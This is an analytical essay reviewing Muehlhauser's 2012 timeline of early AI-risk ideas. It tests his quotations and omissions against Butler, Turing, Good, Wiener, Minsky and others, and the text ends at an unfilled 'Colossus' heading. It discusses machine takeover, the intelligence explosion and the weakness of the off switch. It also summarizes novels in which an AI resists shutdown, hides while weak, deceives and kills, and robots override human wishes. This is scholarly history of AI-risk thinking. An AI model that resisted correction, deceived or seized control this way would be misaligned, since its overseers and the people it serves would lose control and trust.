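# Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas about AI risk

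## What the 2012 timeline is and how it was made

*AI Risk & Opportunity: A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments* is a list of thirteen dated entries that Luke Muehlhauser, under the username lukeprog, posted on the internet forum LessWrong on 31 March 2012. In each entry he names a work and the idea about dangerous machine intelligence that he thought first appeared there. The list begins in 1863 with the English writer Samuel Butler and ends in 1993 with the American novelist and computer science professor Vernor Vinge.

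Much of the list concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent catastrophe. The usual cause is a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The British statistician I. J. Good used an earlier term, "ultraintelligent machine". In a 1965 passage that *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* reproduces, he defined it as a machine that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones. He called the resulting rapid rise in ability an "intelligence explosion".

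Histories of the subject commonly start with that 1965 passage. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with it in the first sentence. Muehlhauser's timeline starts earlier. Butler appears 96 years before the first of Good's three entries, and the 1965 paper appears only as a cross-reference.

### Muehlhauser, his institute and the series

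In March 2012 Muehlhauser was executive director of the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, had formed in 2000. Its stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was closely tied to LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and AI that had grown out of essays Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. Most of Muehlhauser's readers therefore already knew Yudkowsky's arguments, but few would have known Butler's.

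The institute had a reputation for not writing down its arguments. Later in 2012, Karnofsky criticized it on behalf of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Muehlhauser read a draft and replied that the criticisms were generally either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing". He said he was working on both problems.

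The timeline belongs to a series, "AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis", which Muehlhauser began on 4 March. He assumed that AI might cause human extinction or help to build a utopia, and asked what people should do about it. He argued that they could not find the answer by trial and error, because nobody can run several intelligence explosions and keep the best one. They would have to make predictions, and he wanted the forum's help with this. On 1 April, the day after the timeline, Muehlhauser (2012) turned to strategy itself in *AI Risk & Opportunity: Questions We Want Answered*. It lists twenty-five questions, including how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, which open problems are too dangerous to discuss in public, and how safety researchers should deal with governments.

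Two posts of history came between the introduction and the questions. The first, "Humanity's Efforts So Far", is the timeline's companion post, and the two are easy to confuse because they share many quotations. The companion is a narrative that, like the timeline, starts with Butler, but partway through Muehlhauser cut his survey short to concentrate on three living people: Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Muehlhauser apologised for giving Yudkowsky the most room and explained that the two worked together.

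Muehlhauser ordered the timeline by idea and date, and none of the three men leads an entry. Bostrom and Yudkowsky appear in cross-references, and Hanson doesn't appear in any of the thirteen entries. The two posts also differ in places in what they include. In the companion post, Muehlhauser suggested that John W. Campbell's 1935 story "The Machine" contained perhaps the earliest description of a self-improving machine. He left that story out of the timeline, which mentions Campbell only for a 1932 story, in a cross-reference under Butler.

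### The selection rule and the form of an entry

Muehlhauser described the timeline as incomplete and limited it to "significant novel ideas and arguments related to AI as a potential catastrophic risk". He excluded works that dealt only with whether machines could think or when they would. The timeline therefore omits the British mathematician Alan Turing's famous 1950 paper on whether machines can think, but includes his much less famous 1951 talk, in which he expected machines to take control. Muehlhauser's example of an excluded forecast is a 1998 paper by Bostrom, though the timeline would have excluded it anyway because it stops in 1993.

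Muehlhauser gave more weight to novelty than to fame. When a commenter proposed the film *The Terminator* (1984) because it is what most people think of when they hear about AI risk, Muehlhauser asked which important new idea it had contributed. The commenter doubted that there was one, and Muehlhauser did not add the film. The timeline therefore does not show what the public feared at a given date or which works had the most readers.

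These are the thirteen entries, with Muehlhauser's headings shortened:

| Year | Leading work | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler, "Darwin Among the Machines" | Machines may supplant humanity; people should give them up |
| 1921 | Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* (play) | Robots as an existential risk |
| 1947 | Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands" (novelette) | Human values are complex and fragile; a machine may obey an order disastrously |
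| 1948–1949 | John von Neumann, lectures on automata | A precursor of the intelligence explosion |
| 1951 | Alan Turing, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory" | Takeover may follow soon after machine thinking |
| 1959 | I. J. Good, "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata" | The intelligence explosion; the need for human-friendly goals |
| 1966 | D. F. Jones, *Colossus* (novel) | A military race to build superintelligence; a single world authority |
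| 1970 | I. J. Good, "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers" | An association to study the problem; the weakness of the off switch; a pointless machine world |
| 1974 | Julius Lukasiewicz, "The Ignorance Explosion" | People cannot predict much beyond superintelligence |
| 1977 | Thomas J. Ryan, *The Adolescence of P-1* (novel) | Stealthy spread through networks; self-preservation; deception |
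| 1982 | I. J. Good, a work without a title in the timeline | Build the superintelligence first, then ask it about ethics |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* | AI is dangerous, but people may need it against other dangers |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity" | Physical confinement will probably fail |

Eleven of the thirteen entries fall between 1947 and 1993, and four of the thirteen lead with a work of fiction. Muehlhauser often put several ideas in one heading, separated by semicolons, so the headings contain twenty-one ideas in all. Six of these, more than a quarter, are credited to Good. This fits a little awkwardly with Muehlhauser's opening remark that such ideas do not spring from "a Few Great Men" but change gradually as they pass from person to person over decades.

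A typical entry gives the year, the idea in bold, the author and work, and then a quotation. Six entries also have a "see also" list. The one under Butler points to his novel *Erewhon* (1872) and Campbell's 1932 story. Other lists run forward in time, from Good in 1959 to Vinge in the 1990s and Yudkowsky in 2008, so a reader can follow an idea into the writing of Muehlhauser's own circle.

Most of the entries are easy to check because a reader can compare the bold heading with the author's words quoted directly below it. The fiction entries are harder to check. For Čapek, Jones and Ryan, Muehlhauser gives only a plot summary, and for Williamson he adds only the one rule that the story's robots obey. The entry for *Colossus* includes a long quotation, but it comes from another author, Cade, who made a similar argument in the same year. In these entries Muehlhauser himself infers the idea from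 the story, and he often states it in later vocabulary. He describes the plots of 1947 and 1977 in terms from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he cited as "forthcoming". In May 2013 he added a comment under the timeline just to have something to link to.

The reference list in *AI Risk & Opportunity* is less careful than the entries. It has thirty-five works but omits two that Muehlhauser quotes at length, Cade (1966) and Good (1982). The 1982 entry is based entirely on the Good text, so a reader who wants to verify that entry has only a surname and a year to search with.

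Muehlhauser kept adding finds in the comments. On the day he published the timeline, he posted a long extract from a 1974 paper by Versenyi on whether robots can be moral. On 1 May 2012 he noted that von Neumann, in a 1948 lecture, may have been the first to speak explicitly of machines that create machines more intelligent than themselves. The timeline's 1948–1949 entry quotes the same lecture, which suggests that he revised the entry after posting it. In November 2013 he added a 1951 remark by Good that hints at the intelligence explosion. That remark stayed in the comments, and in 2016 the timeline's entry on the intelligence explosion was still dated 1959.

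### Why the list stops in 1993

Muehlhauser said he stopped at 1993 because interest in the subject grew after that and the number of new ideas per decade rose quickly, so continuing would have been a much larger job. He said he might extend the timeline in a future post, but in May 2016 it still ended with Vinge.

He also pointed to the Extropians' mailing list, which opened in 1991, as the source of much of the later material. The Extropians were an online circle of technological optimists, many of them libertarians, who hoped to transform the human condition through science. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky all wrote on the list, and Muehlhauser credited it with many ideas that its members later developed in public. He uploaded all the messages he could find from 1998 onward. Earlier discussions were private by agreement among the subscribers, he wrote, and getting everyone's permission to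 publish them would be "a nearly impossible task".

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had posted to the list from 1997 to 2003 according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, went through the files a week later. He found that the website they came from blocked search engines, so none of the messages showed up in Google, and on 8 April he announced a public mirror that Google could index. He also found messages from 1996 and 1997 in the archive, which showed that Muehlhauser was wrong to call everything before 1998 private. When Dai asked why he had done so, Muehlhauser answered on 23 May, "I probably got the year wrong."

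Messages from the list indicate that the change came in 1996. In *History/archive of list*, Freeman (1996) told a fellow subscriber on 2 August that the "former list" had been private and that members had needed the author's permission to forward a message. Anyone who put the old messages on the web would have to ask "a ton of people" or take the blame for not asking. The current list already had a public web archive, which Freeman had tried and found to work. Muehlhauser was right about the privacy rule but off by about two years on when it ended.

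The early messages may be lost. In June 1999 a subscriber named Harvey Newstrom explained that the list had once been for paying members only and that nobody had archived its early messages. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Nextropians*, largely in capital letters. He compared the loss of five years of messages to the burning of the library of Alexandria and told the people responsible that he would have to shoot them.

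This gap is a real weakness in a list of first appearances, and it overlaps the period the timeline covers. The private years began in 1991, two years before Vinge's essay, and without those messages nobody can tell whether a subscriber had already argued that a superintelligence would talk its way out of confinement. Many messages do survive, and anyone who continued Muehlhauser's list would have to start with them. A searchable edition built by a LessWrong user, described in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, began with 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors and later grew to 256,000. In *A double feature on the Extropians*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) read through the archive and was surprised by how much of the present debate about AI and existential risk the mailing list's members had covered by 1996.

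### Wei Dai's objection

On 1 April, a week before he announced the mirror, Wei Dai wrote that he was not sure the post had been worth Muehlhauser's time. He thought that most people on the forum had no strong interest in history for its own sake, and that knowing who first came up with an idea did little to show what anyone should do now to make a good outcome more likely. His objection had some weight here because Muehlhauser had borrowed the series' guiding question, which direction to push the future in, from him, and two of the twenty-five strategy questions include Wei Dai's notes.

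Muehlhauser replied the same day. He said that most of the time spent on the two historical posts was not his, because he had relied heavily on research and editing assistants. He did not name them or say which had found what. He then defended the history itself, arguing that an accurate picture of how the ideas developed, and of how many people contributed to them, could reduce "unwarranted hero worship". Some LessWrong readers complained that the companion post treated Yudkowsky like a figure in a school history book, and one said this was exactly why outsiders accused the forum of worshipping him. Another reader reported the opposite effect, estimating that their own hero worship had dropped by 20 to 40 percent.

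Muehlhauser also hoped the history would help people estimate how often thinkers reach conclusions about AI risk independently. The timeline is poorly suited to that, because it leaves out most people who reached an idea after the first, and Muehlhauser seldom says whether a later author had read an earlier one. The 1966 entry, where Jones and Cade make much the same point in the same year, comes closest to showing independent discovery, but nothing in the entry rules out a common source.

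Muehlhauser's remaining reason was that there had always been "a remote chance" of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere. He found none, but he could easily have overlooked an idea with no modern counterpart, because he recognised many of the old ideas by their likeness to ones that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had since named. His search therefore doesn't show that his circle had already absorbed everything useful by 2012.

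Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that the post was mostly a by-product of Muehlhauser's reading. He thought it could still show a casual visitor that publications on the subject went back many decades.

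## The entries on machines overtaking people

Six of the thirteen entries are about machines that surpass people in ability and then, usually, in power. They are the entries for Butler, Čapek, von Neumann, Turing, Good in 1959 and Lukasiewicz. Muehlhauser left words out of the Butler and Turing quotations that change how the passages read.

### Butler's letter and how far he meant it

Butler wrote "Darwin Among the Machines" in New Zealand, where he had read *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in 1859. The Christchurch newspaper *The Press* published it as a letter on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius", and the collection *Canterbury Pieces* has the full text. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. In his account, machines survive if they are useful to people, much as plants and animals survive by natural selection. He says the mechanical kingdom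 develops far faster than the plant and animal kingdoms, and that people keep adding "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will be to machines what intellect has been to humanity. He concludes that people are making their own successors and will, "in the course of ages", find themselves the inferior race.

Butler predicts that people, as the inferior race, will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably be better off than in their present wild state. The machines will treat them kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. Butler admits that this dependence might end if machines developed reproductive organs. He notes that machinery already makes machinery, but he thinks the days of "flirtation, courtship, and matrimony" between steam engines are very remote.

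Muehlhauser's heading for Butler's letter is "Machine intelligence as an existential risk to humanity". His quotation uses an ellipsis to skip from the inferior race to the supremacy of the machines, omitting the whole passage about kind treatment. Humans do not die out in the letter. They permanently lose control over the future, which might still count as an existential catastrophe, but Butler presented this as a probable improvement. The letter therefore does describe machines supplanting people, but it only arguably describes an existential risk.

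In the heading, Muehlhauser also credits Butler with recommending that people give up machines. Butler did write that "war to the death" should begin at once and that every machine should be destroyed. Muehlhauser ends the quotation there, but in the next lines Butler adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. A reader who refuses to destroy the machines thus proves him right, which makes the call look more like a debating trick than a policy. Butler closes by presenting the subject "gratis" to the local Philosophical Society and offering to work on it himself "at some future and indefinite period".

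Two years later, Butler contradicted the letter in the same newspaper. In "Lucubratio Ebria", he wrote that "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, had been mistaken to expect machines to triumph over mankind. He now described machines as extra limbs that people add to their bodies, so that an umbrella or a railway train is part of the human organism.

In 1872 Butler worked the original idea into his novel *Erewhon*, and some critics thought he was laughing at Charles Darwin. Butler apologised to Darwin in a letter dated 11 May. He called the theory that machines would supplant the human race "obviously absurd" and wrote that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had wanted the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. The disclaimer also applies to his 1863 newspaper letter, because Butler said in the preface to the revised edition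 of *Erewhon* that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote.

Butler had a reason to play the idea down, since he admired Darwin and was afraid of having offended him. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, take him more seriously. They write that he wrestled with the question throughout his career and, in *Erewhon*, feared that machines were evolving as parasites on their makers. Both readings can be partly true, since Butler almost certainly did not want every machine destroyed but kept returning to the analogy for years. The timeline's heading is faithful to the letter's words, but it is weak evidence that anyone in 1863 held the view.

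### Čapek's robots and Turing's debt to Butler

The timeline's first entry on human extinction is *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. It was published in 1920 and first staged in 1921, the year Muehlhauser gives. He writes that robots "grow in power and intelligence" and destroy everyone except one person. In Taylor and Dorin's account of the plot, the revolt starts with a change to the robots' feelings rather than their intelligence. A factory makes the robots from biochemical parts as cheap labour, without feelings or the ability to reproduce. One of its scientists then experiments with giving them pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and rise up.

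Čapek's robots still need people when they revolt. New robots cannot be made without a secret formula, which is all the humans have to bargain with when the robots surround the factory. Butler had thought that machines would have to treat people well if they could not reproduce without them, but Čapek's robots rebel despite that dependence. The 1921 entry therefore adds more to Butler than its heading, "Robots as an existential risk", suggests.

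Turing's entry is for a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". Muehlhauser credits it with the idea that machine takeover might follow soon after machine thinking, and the text supports him. Turing assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible, then said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". His reasons, which Muehlhauser's quotation replaces with an ellipsis, were that the machines would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He did not mention machines designing better machines.

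The timeline's quotation from Turing ends with him expecting the machines "to take control", followed by another ellipsis. The ellipsis replaces the rest of his sentence, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Muehlhauser opened the timeline by saying that ideas grow as they pass from mind to mind, and in the omitted words Turing names Butler, an earlier author on the same list. Without them, Butler's 1863 entry and Turing's 1951 entry look like independent discoveries.

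The companion post has the same cut and also a wrong date. There Muehlhauser joins the passage to a sentence from Turing's 1950 paper and dates both to 1950. The timeline's date of 1951 is correct, and a reader who looked for the takeover passage in the 1950 paper would not find it. That paper does list the machine chapters of *Erewhon* among its references, so Turing had Butler in mind in both years.

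It is also unclear how seriously Turing meant the prediction, since he liked to tease people who thought human intellect was safe from competition. But he gave the danger a rough date in a BBC broadcast in May 1951, which suggests he was serious. Although he expected machines to take over quickly once they could think, he said that if they ever surpassed people, it would almost certainly be "within the next millennium".

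### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann came to the subject through automata, abstract or physical machines that operate by fixed rules. He asked what an automaton would need to build another one. A factory machine is usually more complicated than the parts it makes. In the 1948 lecture that Muehlhauser quotes, von Neumann supposed that all simple automata can likewise produce only automata less complicated than themselves, so each generation degenerates from the last.

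He argued that this stops being true above a certain minimum level of complication, where automata can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities". One workable design combines an assembler, which builds whatever its instructions describe, with a device that copies instructions. Given instructions that describe the whole machine, the machine gathers parts, assembles a duplicate and puts a copy of the instructions inside. With different instructions, the same assembler could build something more complicated than itself. Most of the complication lies in the instructions, which a machine can copy without understanding them.

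In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann called the process above the threshold "explosive", because each automaton could produce others more complex and "of higher potentialities than itself". Muehlhauser thought this came very close to the intelligence explosion. The wording is close, but the passage is about complexity, and von Neumann doesn't say that the more complex automata are better at designing their successors. He also doesn't say where the improved instructions come from or how fast the process would be.

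Living things already satisfy his condition. Simple organisms have had more complex descendants over billions of years, and none of them designed its offspring. In an intelligence explosion, the thing that improves must also do the improving, so "precursor idea", the term in Muehlhauser's heading, is accurate.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good gave a lecture on 17 December 1958 at an IBM research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, which IBM issued the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Most of it concerns the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's network of artificial neurons. Near the end, Good says that once a machine is good enough, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", it can start designing an even better machine. He says an "explosion" will then clearly occur, and people will hand all the problems of science and technology over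 to machines. The outcome, he says, might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Muehlhauser quotes this passage except for the price, and it fully supports his heading.

Muehlhauser left out Good's next paragraph, which explains why the change might be sudden. Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", a phrase von Neumann had also used. There would then be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many. Good therefore called simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

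The fuller version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, his paper of 1965. Its argument runs as follows:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
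4. The better machine is also a better designer, so the process repeats and human intelligence is soon far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good based his case for the first premise partly on cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money, though he gave no calculation to support that figure.

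Good wrote in a 1962 essay that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Building one with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but a further small percentage would be enough for "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good assumed that once a machine reached the human range, covering the differences between human minds would add little to the cost. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the essay at length in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project.

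Good also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could keep its job and gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. This answers the story's objection but assumes that the machine wants to improve.

The second premise is hard to dispute, and the third follows fairly well from the first two. People designed the original machine, so a much better designer should be able to improve on it. The fourth step is the weak point, because a series of machines can keep getting better forever without an intelligence explosion if the improvements become smaller or take longer. Good needed a further premise about the rate of improvement, and neither paper has one.

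An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose that the first redesign takes two years.

| Illustration: each later redesign takes | First five redesigns (years) | Total after five | Total after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| half as long as the one before | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 3.9 years | just under 4 years |
| the same time | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 years | 20 years |
| one and a half times as long | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75, 10.1 | 26.4 years | 227 years |

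In the top row, the total time never passes four years, however many redesigns there are. If the first redesign takes *T* years and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, the whole series finishes within *T*/(1 − *r*) years, provided that *r* is less than one. In the bottom row, the machines still improve, but there is no intelligence explosion. Real factories and experiments also take some minimum time, so an actual series would eventually have to stop following the pattern in the top row.

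Good's conclusion requires gains that are large as well as quick. If the first redesign made the machine 10 percent better, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, even an endless series would leave it only about 21 percent better. His premises allow for such gains, but they don't justify his word "unquestionably".

Muehlhauser's date of 1959 for the idea is also open to question. When Good stated the argument in 1965, he cited three of his earlier writings, which he evidently thought belonged together. The earliest is a 1951 review of a book by D. R. Hartree, which is probably the 1951 remark that Muehlhauser later added in the comments.

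### Good's dates

Muehlhauser excluded forecasts, so Good's dates are not in the timeline. In the 1959 report, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. This assumed that someone would manage it within the next hundred years, which he considered more likely than not. In the 1962 essay, he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978 and put the cost at $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

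By 1965, I. J. Good said only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. In 1970 he estimated 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given eight years earlier. All of these dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

Good's argument doesn't need a date, so leaving out his guesses about dates was consistent with a list of ideas. But the omission makes Good look more accurate than he was, because readers see the reasoning that lasted and none of the predictions that failed. The failed predictions are also some evidence against the cost premise, since he based both his dates and his prices on guesses about how hard it would be to build a brain. Muehlhauser later collected the dates in the 2016 study.

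### Lukasiewicz and the limits of prediction

The 1974 entry quotes "The Ignorance Explosion", in which Julius Lukasiewicz writes that human survival may depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, or that the machine may take over and make the human race redundant. He thinks "a merely intelligent man" is unlikely to predict the effects of such a device, but he finds the temptation to speculate irresistible. Muehlhauser credits him with the idea that people can't predict much of what follows superintelligence.

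The quotation supports the heading, but the idea was not new. Good had opened his 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", and a few pages later he raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant. Lukasiewicz's wording is too close to Good's to be a coincidence. Good also made the point about prediction. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines will make all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In his conclusions he expected the intelligence explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way". By Muehlhauser's own standard of novelty, this entry should be dated 1965 and credited to Good, which would give Good a seventh idea in the list.

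### Earlier machines that improve themselves

The idea of a self-improving machine also predates Good. In August 2011, seven months before the timeline, a LessWrong user posted a passage from an 1847 issue of the periodical *The Primitive Expounder*. It is about a hand-cranked calculator that a salesman was showing to travellers on the way to Cincinnati. The writer worries that schoolchildren will stop thinking if a machine can do their sums. He then wonders whether such machines, once perfected, might "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects" and produce ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind".

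The passage describes self-improvement leading to superhuman thought, sixteen years before Butler's letter and more than a century before Good's lecture. But it is only one exclamation at the end of a complaint about calculators, and the writer gives no reason to think such self-improvement could happen. Nothing suggests that any of the later authors had read him.

Campbell's story "The Machine", which Muehlhauser had quoted in the companion post, is a more serious omission. The people of a distant planet build machines that can think and assign one of them to build a better machine. Progress is slow at first, but "as it improved itself, it advanced more and more rapidly". Campbell explicitly described in 1935 the acceleration that Good's argument depends on but that Good did not state. Campbell's machine is not a threat, but it looks after its makers so thoroughly that they decline and begin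 to worship it. It finally leaves so that they can learn to live without it.

Taylor and Dorin found an earlier example of machines that design their own offspring in S. Fowler Wright's 1929 story "Automata". They also describe Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution", in which machines facing an alien invasion design a superintelligent machine, which leads to a series of still more sophisticated ones. Muehlhauser included fiction elsewhere, so these stories belonged in the timeline as much as *Colossus* did. It would be safer for the 1959 entry to mark the first time someone argued that an intelligence explosion was a real prospect and gave a mechanism and a price.

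## The entries on machine goals and human control

The other seven entries are about what goals machines would have and whether people could still stop them. In the three that lead with fiction, Muehlhauser labels the plots with later terms from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Such a label can mean that the story's author argued for the idea, or only that something in the plot fits it.

### Williamson's rule and Ryan's program

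The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) follow one rule, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, they end up interfering with every part of human life and lobotomising people who resist. Muehlhauser calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that a machine literally fulfils its goal but in a way its makers did not want.

The label fits because the rule itself causes the disaster. Almost everything people do carries some risk of harm, so a powerful machine that guards everyone from harm has a reason to forbid almost everything. But the rule also requires the machines to obey, and people who resist presumably want them to stop, so the outcome follows only if protection outranks obedience. Isaac Asimov had ranked the two that way in his laws of robotics, under which a robot must obey people unless doing so would cause someone harm.

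Muehlhauser also credits the story with the idea that human values are complex and fragile. Yudkowsky meant that people value many different things, that no short rule captures them all, and that leaving one out could ruin the result. Williamson describes the failure of only one short rule, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the makers should have worded that rule better.

In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student named Gregory Burgess writes a program that spreads from computer to computer. When he tries to shut it down, it stops responding and he assumes it is gone. Kirkus Reviews (1977) reported that the program takes over 114 systems on its first day and is looking for better hardware several years later. By then it occupies almost every computer in the United States and can hold a conversation.

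Muehlhauser credits this plot with convergent instrumental goals, aims such as self-preservation and gaining resources that are useful for almost any final goal. The usual argument for them is that a machine cannot achieve its goal, whatever it is, after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. But Burgess designed P-1 to seek out more computers and later added features to help it avoid detection. P-1 tells him that these aims were similar enough to hunger and fear to start it towards self-awareness. It later works out for itself that power failures and people threaten it, which is closer to Bostrom's idea, but nothing in the plot implies that a machine built for another purpose would behave the same way.

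The other label, "treacherous turn", is Bostrom's term for a machine that behaves well while weak and acts against people once it is strong. P-1 hides while it is weak, so nobody has a chance to trust it. When it returns, it gives Burgess money to develop a better computer memory. It kills an investigator it considers dangerous. When soldiers attack, it sets off explosives around the building to keep them out, but Burgess's side persuades it to let them in to avoid loss of life. It detonates the remaining explosives only after Burgess dies. The Kirkus reviewer found P-1 "outrageously fetching", an unexpected response to a warning about treachery.

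Ryan's novel may not be the first with such events. David Gerrold's 1972 novel *When HARLIE Was One* dealt with a machine's self-preservation and a computer virus.

There is still a good case for using fiction. Good remarked in his 1965 paper that people seldom made his point about keeping the machine docile outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" (quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*). A storyteller has to give the machine an instruction, put it in a situation and work out what it does, and readers can then judge whether the outcome follows. Philosophers use thought experiments in much the same way. The outcome does follow in Williamson's story, so the story can count as an early statement of a mechanism that others argued for later. It cannot show that the outcome is likely, because Williamson chose it. Ryan's story is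 weaker evidence, since P-1 behaves as it does largely because of how Burgess programmed it.

### Norbert Wiener's missing paper

The timeline's largest omission is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which argued that the danger Williamson had dramatised was real. Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He gave the paper as a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and the journal *Science* printed it the following May. Wiener does not appear in any of the timeline's entries or "see also" lists.

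Wiener completely rejected the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, so that people can always step in and change what it does. Learning programs for checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. People might be able to understand any machine in principle, he wrote, but understanding it could take them longer than the machine needs to finish its task. This can happen even if the machine is faster than people but no more intelligent.

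An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he gets no information about his body's position. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which might bankrupt its owner with unsellable bottles before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier.

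His most serious example was a learning machine in charge of launching weapons in a "push-button war". It would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably be dead before there were enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The disaster happens only if the purpose is wrong and nobody can correct the machine in time, so the argument applies much less to a slow machine or one that stops regularly for inspection. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a reply in *Science* the same year.

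Wiener also compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and subservient, but he wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. This argument is weaker than the one about speed, because the Greeks had wishes of their own before anyone enslaved them, whereas the makers of a machine choose its goals, or at least try to. A conflict would arise only if the makers chose badly or the machine acquired other goals.

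Muehlhauser knew about the slavery argument. The extract from Versenyi's 1974 paper that he posted in the comments discusses it as Wiener's "slave paradox". Wiener's name appears nowhere else on the page. In 2013 a LessWrong user, who evidently thought Wiener's 1960 paper would be new to other readers, posted extracts from it and was struck by their "strong overlap" with themes the forum had been discussing, including Yudkowsky's writing on wishes.

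Muehlhauser's selection rule doesn't explain why he left out Wiener's paper, which is about catastrophe and falls well within his dates. Wiener's point about speed was new enough for its own entry. Muehlhauser might have answered that Williamson had the idea first, but nothing in his summary of Williamson's story resembles that point.

### Versenyi and Minsky on knowing what people want

Versenyi gave the general argument missing from Williamson's story. He wrote that to make an intelligent robot safe, its makers would have to build all their own purposes into it, including what they would want in every future situation. This would require "almost infinite knowledge". Asimov's laws have the same problem, because a robot cannot protect people from harm without knowing what harms them. Versenyi thought that a robot with the same body and mind as a human being would know this as well as anyone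 does, but it would be much less useful and only as safe as a person.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, went further in a 1984 afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*. He expected programming to change completely, with people stating what they wanted and large programs working out how to do it. He warned that the more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more they risk finding out too late that it misunderstood them. He and Wiener both illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story about a talisman that grants wishes. In Wiener's retelling, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

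Minsky then made a new point, rejecting people's belief that they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it. He said that "we simply aren't made that way", and the version that Muehlhauser quotes in the companion post continues, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." Wiener had worried that people would communicate their purpose incompletely. If Minsky was right, even perfect communication would not be enough, because people have no single, settled purpose to communicate.

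Minsky saw the greatest danger in programs that make themselves more powerful, since a slight accident of design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. He illustrated this claim with fictional examples (Williamson's robots, Jones's Colossus, Arthur C. Clarke's HAL and a character in Vinge's story) but gave separate reasons for it. Minsky's discussion is the clearest early statement of the complexity of values among the works Muehlhauser lists, yet it appears only under "see also" in the 1947 entry.

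### *Colossus* and the arms race

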